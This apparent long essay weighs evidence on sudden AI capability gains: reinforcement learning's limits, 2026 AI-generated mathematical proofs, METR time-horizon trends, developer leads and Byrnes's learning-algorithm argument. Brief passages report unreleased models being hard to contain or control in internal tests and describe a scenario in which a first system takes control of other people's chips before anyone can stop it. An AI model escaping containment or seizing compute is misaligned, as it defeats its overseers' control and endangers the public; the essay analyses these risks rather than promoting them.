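Failed problems are hard to learn from because, if all eight attempts score 0, each one equals the group average and every advantage is 0. Chen and colleagues addressed this by penalising wrong attempts, which makes those answers less likely but doesn't show the model a correct one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead supplied correct solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose about twenty problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained it on a teacher's solutions,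 and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the score for 256 tries by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The method added only about sixty worked solutions, which is very little content compared with the trillions of tokens that models are trained on.

A newer study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal signals of an arithmetic mistake hardly changed. Bangera and Gupta concluded, like the sceptics, that training had only sharpened existing skills. However, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, where Yue and colleagues would expect a fall. The increase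 is only three problems out of 128, too few to support either side. Arithmetic is also a poor test of new ability, since the model could solve nearly all the problems at the start.

There is a deeper problem with treating 256 tries as the limit of what a model can do. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually reach a correct solution, so any problem can be solved if *k* is large enough. The useful limit is therefore the number of tries that is practical. Suppose that a proof takes fifty steps and the base model gets each right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10^15. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% a step, the chance becomes about one in thirteen. Even if training only made existing skills more reliable,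 the model could then complete a proof that the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument formally, holding that a model can build long solutions by getting better at the small steps it can already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear whether they can learn wholly new ones. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect may depend on the task. It says training mostly sharpens skills where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour where it only just fails. Mathematics consists largely of long combinations of known steps, so a system that could only combine them might still achieve a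 lot.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept much of the ceiling argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they wrote that developers had used up, or soon would, most of the human data that can improve a strong model, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They concluded that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. The agents they propose would act over months or years instead of in single conversations, and would get their rewards from measurements in the world instead of a rater's opinion of what should work.

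They also worried that a system trained to imitate human reasoning would inherit old errors. One trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have thought about physics in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and one trained on earlier writing might have attributed the same events to spirits or gods. To escape an accepted error, a system has to make predictions, test them and notice when they fail.

Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver helped to lead. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and produced a hundred million more by practising with Lean, a programming language that checks each step of a proof. In 2024, it and a companion program for geometry performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's checks showed for certain whether an attempt had succeeded, as the rules do in Go.

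Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in 2026 to build a system that learns without human data. This plan is more radical than the approach behind AlphaProof, which needed human proofs to get started. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came from methods that also used human data.

### How AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

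The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. Under the official rules, a proof of blowup can include an outside force acting on the fluid, as long as the force is smooth.

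OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found such a blowup. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others looked for a blowup.

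Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the rest. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches ever thinner, while the forces within the fluid grow enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, which confirmed it. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

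The result depended on much earlier human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had worked on it for years while most of their field relied on computer simulation. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, outlined their method, which starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slower motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then a finer ripple is added to that one. Repeating this endlessly produces the blowup, but the forces needed at each stage had always added up to a rough one. The missing step was to make the total force smooth, and nobody had published a way to do it.

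The system therefore went beyond what people had written, starting from a point people had reached. OpenAI's staff helped by choosing the problems, moving agents to the most promising one and passing ideas between groups. This help did not supply the missing step, but it means the 88 hours measure the company's effort rather than that of a model working alone.

### How far past the human record do the other proofs go?

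In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that when waves come together at a point, the extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. Yang Liang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof, found on 18 October and checked in Lean the next day, covers every dimension. The key to it is an auxiliary equation that the model constructed. The result also settles two other famous conjectures that follow from it, one of which people did not prove in three dimensions until 2025.

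The same announcement included a result that is even harder to explain as imitation. Computer scientists had long believed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem can't be solved much faster than by exponential search. Hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's system proved it false, and Lean confirmed the proof. A model that repeated the most common view in its training text would have given the opposite answer. A proof checker's results don't depend on expert opinion, so a system that trains or works with one has a way to get past the errors that worried Silver and Sutton.

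These were not isolated successes. On 6 October OpenAI had released work on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, chosen from about 4,000 that its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of those attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many candidates. The average result cost a few hundred dollars in compute. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours.

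The most famous result came in November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao notes that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Tao writes that, on a first look, it seems to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a body of theory that mathematicians have developed since the 1960s to connect distant parts of their subject.

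That observation partly supports each side of the dispute. The system was not limited to theorems that people had already proved, and one general kind of model worked across fields that usually take human specialists years to enter. But it reached the Riemann hypothesis by using more accumulated theory than most mathematicians ever learn, not by finding a short argument that everyone had missed, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

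Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because, as in Go, the answers follow from exactly known rules and a program can recognise success. These proofs therefore extend AlphaGo Zero's lesson from one board game to a large and important science. They don't show how well the same systems would do in fields where testing a new idea requires an experiment.

### Was unpublished human work an input?

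"What humans have written" includes private drafts, and two disputes are about whether a system used them. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University already had a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force while OpenAI's agents were at work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes the disagreement. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He said that almost nobody else was following the approach with an outside force, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on his sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

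According to a later statement reported by Smithsonian magazine, Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. The two statements are compatible if older sessions might have entered the training data. The breakthrough on the Euler equations came on 15 August, within those two months, but the pair had been working for most of a year. So the model may have been trained on some of their preparatory work but not on the proof.

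The rumour contributed to the result. OpenAI acknowledges that it prompted the attempt, and knowing that a problem can be solved is valuable to anyone deciding where to spend several million dollars. But the rumour contributed less than a method would have. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly, and its own Euler result used no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's needed one.

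Even if the suspicion were true and the drafts did help, this would support the ceiling argument less than it might seem to, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied heavily on language models. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean verified it. Credit might move from one group to another, but models trained on human text would still have supplied much of the new argument.

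Anthropic's disputed discovery in biology is harder to judge. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported the next month that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

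If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing in the same databases, as often happens in science. But a proof can be checked on its own, while this discovery is a pattern in DNA whose function was still unknown in early October. A hint about where to look would also have helped more here than with a proof, since much of the work was choosing what to search for. Until the history of the search is clearer, the enzyme is much weaker evidence than the proofs are that models can go beyond human knowledge.

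Private drafts can't plausibly explain all of the year's results. Mathematicians would have needed unpublished solutions to hundreds of open problems in many fields, and would have had to share most of them with one company's products. The disputes may still affect how much human content later models receive. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising ideas for fear that a company will rush to finish them first.

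### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Researchers could avoid the question of leaked work by training a model only on old text and asking it for something discovered later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed such a test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

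The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also calculated that gravity bends light, though his figure was half the correct one. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by a tiny amount that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The model's theory could be checked against that shift, which Einstein's finished theory gives exactly, but a wrong theory can easily be adjusted to match a single number. With a cut-off before 1905, the model would have to work out much more for itself.

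Models with historical cut-offs already exist. In late 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of text from before a cut-off year, the earliest of which is 1913. The group wants to use them to study how people in the past saw the world, not to test discovery. They were trained on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio the corrected Chinchilla formula recommends. But 80 billion tokens is only about 0.5% of what R1-Zero's base model trained on, and a model as small as Ranke-4B would struggle with modern school mathematics.

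Success in Hassabis's test would therefore be more informative than failure. It would be strong evidence that a system can reach a major new theory from earlier human knowledge, provided that the training data contained no later text, such as a misdated book or an editor's introduction. Failure might only mean that too little old writing survives in digital form to train a capable model. Developers could add reinforcement learning to make up for the shortage, but they would have to write the training problems without being influenced by anything discovered after 1911.

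The test would still measure whether a model can identify the problem to solve, which the proofs of 2026 don't. Sogge, the Clay Institute and generations of number theorists had already stated the questions that AI answered, so the systems had exact statements to prove. In 1911 few physicists thought that gravity needed a new geometry, so an examiner who asks the model for one has already supplied part of the discovery.

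## Have capability gains come suddenly, and has one developer kept them?

The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came within about three months, and most of them came from models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they look both sudden and local. Foom requires both, because one system rises within weeks and nobody else can catch up, but either can happen without the other. The atomic bomb was a sudden advance, but the United States kept its monopoly for only four years. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips took about two decades to develop, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them.

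### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. Researchers at AI Impacts measure its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. In an example from their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a record that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They call a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier data followed a trend clear enough that the new point is a real departure from it.

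Many trends in AI are exponential, so the calculation uses doublings. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, and a new model completes tasks eight times as long as the trend predicts. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the model is twelve months ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends, most of them chosen because a jump seemed likely. Ten events caused robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps even in a sample that favoured jumps.

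The size of a jump depends on what one measures and on the curve one fits to the earlier data. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in explosive energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

Another problem is that AI Impacts' threshold for a notable jump, ten years ahead of trend, suits ships and bridges but is too high for fast trends. If task length doubles every four months, ten years is thirty doublings, so a model would have to exceed the trend about a billionfold to qualify. A foom could be well under way before an AI system reached that point. For current AI, a jump of one year would already be remarkable.

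### How sudden was the rise in Go?

Go programs took more than thirty years to rise from human beginner level to superhuman play (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The last part of the rise was much faster. DeepMind wrote in 2016 that a win over a professional had been thought at least a decade away, and Yudkowsky described this as a break of at least a decade from the trend. But DeepMind was describing what experts expected, not the trend. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by about a year.

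DeepMind rated Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1,930 points and AlphaGo Fan at about 3,140, and it treated 230 points as roughly one amateur rank. In the decade before AlphaGo, the best programs had gained very roughly one rank a year. AlphaGo Fan was therefore roughly five ranks, or five years of progress, ahead of Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, was about fourteen ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, so about fourteen years of progress at the old rate had taken two years. The whole series was about twelve years ahead of the old trend, though no single version was ten years ahead of the one before it.

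This estimate is least reliable at the top, where human ranks are no longer very informative. Part of the first jump came from hardware, since AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics chips. Even so, two years of work on one game produced a larger departure from trend than AI Impacts found in either of its two AI cases.

One of those cases is AlexNet. The winning programs in the ImageNet image-recognition contest mislabelled 28% of images in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16% in 2012, making about four years of progress in one. That estimate is weak because it rests on only two earlier results, but being three years ahead of the trend is a small jump for the program that started the deep learning boom. A modest jump on one test can evidently come before a very large change in a field.

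For chess, the other case, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports steady progress from 1984 to 2018, except for one jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what is probably the same jump to 2007 and puts it at just over five years of progress. AI Impacts has found no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, though it considers the question open.

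### Are "emergent" abilities real jumps?

Language models provided a new kind of evidence for sudden gains. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic right until they reached 13 billion weights, and then accuracy rose sharply.

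Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps were caused by the way researchers scored answers. If a five-digit answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time earns the point 3% of the time. When its accuracy per digit rises to 80%, it earns the point 33% of the time, and at 95% it earns the point 77% of the time. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules. By choosing similarly strict rules, they made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

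Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already found an abrupt change within single training runs. During a short part of training, small transformers form a mechanism that finds an earlier use of the current word and copies what came after it. At the same time, their ability to learn from the text in their input improves sharply.

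Strict scoring therefore explains much of the apparent suddenness, but some skills do form quickly. Schaeffer's argument also helps forecasters less than it seems to, because they must know in advance which finer measure to watch. But the disputed cases are mostly single skills, such as adding numbers or unscrambling words. Nothing in this literature shows a great many abilities rising together, as foom would require.

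### Why can smooth progress still feel abrupt?

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly as developers add compute, but the loss is an average over many tokens, so a skill that matters a great deal to users can appear without visibly changing the curve. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but the overall loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too small to see on a chart.

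People also start to rely on a tool only when it passes some standard. An assistant that finishes half its jobs correctly may save no time, because somebody has to check them all. If it improves to 99%, it may be able to work alone. The number of people using it could therefore rise suddenly even if its abilities improved steadily.

Hanson's emphasis on content doesn't commit him to expecting slow gains. Human knowledge took centuries to accumulate because people had to discover it and each generation had to learn it again. A model only has to be trained on what they wrote. Karpathy's $800 chatbot was trained in under a day and a half on text that would take a person roughly 650 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. If a developer finds the first learning procedure that can use that much text, its system can acquire a huge stock of content within days or weeks.

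This kind of gain is sudden, but one developer can't easily keep it, because rivals can collect most of the same text. It also happens only once for any given body of text. After a system has absorbed what people know, further knowledge has to come from new discoveries by people or machines.

### Task length and other trends up to 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

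*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

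In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. The trend steepened, and no single model accounts for the change. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought far larger training runs might bring a leap in 2025. Several developers did such runs, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

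A better candidate came in early 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. At 130.8 days per doubling, that rise would have taken about five and a half months, so it came about three months early. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead of it. METR had too few long tasks to narrow this range, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

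METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an account in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

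#### How good is the measure?

Two reanalyses suggest that METR's slope is more reliable than its individual horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between about two and thirty minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A small rise in a model's underlying ability could look like a jump if its horizon moves through this range.

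The other reanalysis concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in these times and for people who tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because every one would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. Such an error would shift the whole line without creating a jump. It would be more serious if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, because that could distort the slope. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

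A more basic objection is that clean test tasks exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with internal figures from two companies. The forecast length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating a model's time horizon as the length of job it can take over. It is weaker evidence about sudden gains, because five months is too short to establish a trend.

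#### Has progress sped up at the leading companies?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. Harder tests measure progress once models master the easier ones, so the index can compare models that never took the same tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

The pace of capability gains at Anthropic seems to have doubled again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models on a version of Epoch AI's index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to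 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems that do AI research, the process at the centre of Yudkowsky's scenario. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, the whole trend line is steeper.

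The difference between a step and a steeper line matters to the old dispute because a steeper line gives outsiders more warning. A developer that progresses at twice the old rate for a year ends up one year ahead of the old trend, but outsiders have had that year to notice and respond. A year is longer than the weeks of classic foom, but it is within the two years that Yudkowsky said would still support his argument, provided that one project kept the gain.

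### Can AI systems share what they learn?

Yudkowsky expected separately trained AIs to store their knowledge in incompatible forms. He also argued in 2008 that an AI that improved its own code could not easily sell the change to an AI written differently. Both problems would keep gains local. He thought it would take an immense amount of work "just to set up a language" in which two of the designs at AI conferences could exchange facts, and he expected sharing to get harder for a while as AIs became more sophisticated.

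Developers converged on similar designs, as Hanson had predicted, and trained networks turned out to be reusable. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues connected an existing image network to an existing language model by training a small layer between them and then adjusting the language model. The combined model could answer questions about pictures, and the training took less than a day on eight graphics chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights have been published) and adapt it to a new task without repeating the pretraining.

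#### Merging weights

The most direct way to share learning would be to combine two networks' weights, which works when both began as copies of the same trained network. Call the original weights θ₀. One copy trains on law and ends with weights θ₁, and another trains on medicine and ends with θ₂. Adding both changes to the original gives

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ(θ₂ − θ₀)

where λ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much of each change to include. The merged network often does fairly well in both fields.

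Merging usually fails when networks were trained separately from the start. Suppose one network's first unit detects edges and its second detects colours, while another network has them the other way round. Both work equally well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond to a mixture of edges and colours. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 × ...) equivalent orders, and separately trained networks may not have matching units at all. Researchers have aligned small image networks by finding a good order for their units, but nobody routinely merges unrelated language models this way.

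#### Learning from another model's answers

Language models, however, have a common language that Yudkowsky did not expect, because they all process and generate human text. A developer can therefore distil one model into another by training the second on the first one's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn a small base model from Meta into a passable assistant called Alpaca for less than $600.

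Cheap copies of this kind can look better than they are. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found later that year that such imitators picked up the teacher's confident style, which impressed human raters, but hardly narrowed the gap in factual knowledge. They improved mainly on the kinds of task that the copied answers covered, and their base models limited their performance on the rest. Distillation therefore helps most when the student already has a lot of knowledge and the teacher supplies many worked solutions.

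Developers take the threat seriously. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Whatever the companies gained from these exchanges, it is hard for a developer that sells access to a model to stop customers from training on its outputs. This problem would not have arisen with Yudkowsky's AI in a basement, because no one would have been selling access to it.

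### How far ahead are the leaders?

Published methods, reusable models and distillation should shorten leads, and leads have mostly been short. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and rivals took roughly a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and coding tests.

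Several companies remain close together at the top. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reported in November that OpenAI had the second-best model on its index of test scores. Elon Musk said the same month that Grok 4.8, from his company xAI, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that its successor would be better within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. Musk has an interest in the prediction, but it suggests that at least one rival expects to catch up within months. This fits Hanson's remark in *Foom Update* that the gap between the best systems and the next best is small.

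Open-weight models are also fairly close behind the best closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. A few months later, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. These estimates are based on standard tests, which developers can prepare for, so the lag may be longer in less familiar work.

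A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. At one doubling every 196.5 days, a developer seven months ahead can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival can. At one doubling every 130.8 days, the same lead means tasks three times as long. Neither is close to an advantage over the rest of the world combined. But if the leader's rate of progress doubled while its rivals' stayed the same, the time rivals would need to reach its current level would grow by a year every year.

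### What do the unreleased models change?

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future leading models for internal use only.

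If this is right, public data could make progress look more or less sudden than it was. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months, holds back four and releases the fifth. Outsiders would see more than a year of progress arrive in a day, even though the company had progressed steadily. This could partly explain the apparent step at Mythos. But a real jump in an unreleased model would not appear on any public chart until the company reported it or let an evaluator do so.

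Public rankings could also understate how far ahead the leading companies are. Rivals can't distil an unreleased model, and an open-weight developer a few months behind the best public model may be much further behind the best private one. A company can also use its private model to speed up its own research, so holding the model back for safety might lengthen the company's lead.

The Axios report gives less support to the view that one project will leave all others behind, because it describes the same situation at two competing companies. Secrecy also doesn't mean that rivals couldn't copy the work. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a precaution that makes sense only if rivals could use the information.

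## Could a better learning algorithm still cause a sudden jump?

Most of the evidence on jumps and leads since 2020 comes from large networks that developers first train on human text. A different kind of learner might not follow the same trends. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that somebody will eventually build such a learner, and that its capabilities will rise very suddenly. His argument is the current form of the architecture view. He agrees that language models depend on human content, compute and a great deal of detailed engineering, and he takes this as a sign that they are the wrong kind of system.

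### Byrnes's case from the cortex

The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from experience. The instructions for building the cortex and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes. Yudkowsky had used the size of the genome to argue that a whole mind is fairly simple, and Hanson had replied that adults have learned a great deal since birth. Byrnes avoids that objection by claiming only that the learning algorithm is simple. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, but none has produced a simulation that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes therefore concludes that a powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

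He thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. He expects that developers who want a language model to run a restaurant would collect the files of successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice, whereas a person would just learn the job. He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language and created a new sign language together. He argues that a language model trained on data without any language would not start producing grammar. One reader objected that simulated agents in a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel developed symbols with consistent meanings, though these were far simpler than a human language.

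Byrnes guesses that a system with the right algorithm could be trained to human level, and run, on something like one consumer graphics card. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was around 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten H100s, a common type of AI chip, could do 2 × 10^22 operations in about 23 days at full speed, which roughly agrees with his guess of a couple of weeks for training.

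He also expects very little work between the first impressive version and superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at practically all mental work. He estimates 30 person-years or less, over no more than about two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of learning to reach the level of a skilled human but hardly any further research to go far beyond it. If a system worked out human-level understanding for itself, there would be no reason for its learning to stop there, and its developers could add more units, speed it up and copy it. Byrnes's foom therefore doesn't need an AI that improves its own design, which was central to Yudkowsky's version.

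Cheap training would make it easier to gain a lead, but it would also make it easier for rivals to catch up. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. The first system would stay ahead only if its makers kept the method secret, or if it took control of other people's chips before anyone could stop it. He considers such a takeover quite possible.

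Two developments have counted against Byrnes since he wrote. The mathematical results of 2026 went beyond existing human knowledge, which he had described as a natural ceiling for language models. He also used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a simple idea could stay hidden for a long time. At the time, nobody had found a proof despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof might have been short. The proof that an AI model generated in November 2026 is enormous. A short one may still exist, but for now the example suggests that hard problems can have complicated answers.

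### How much language does a child need?

People learn from far fewer words than language models do, which is the best evidence that a better learning method is possible. A child hears or reads fewer than about 100 million words by age 13. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

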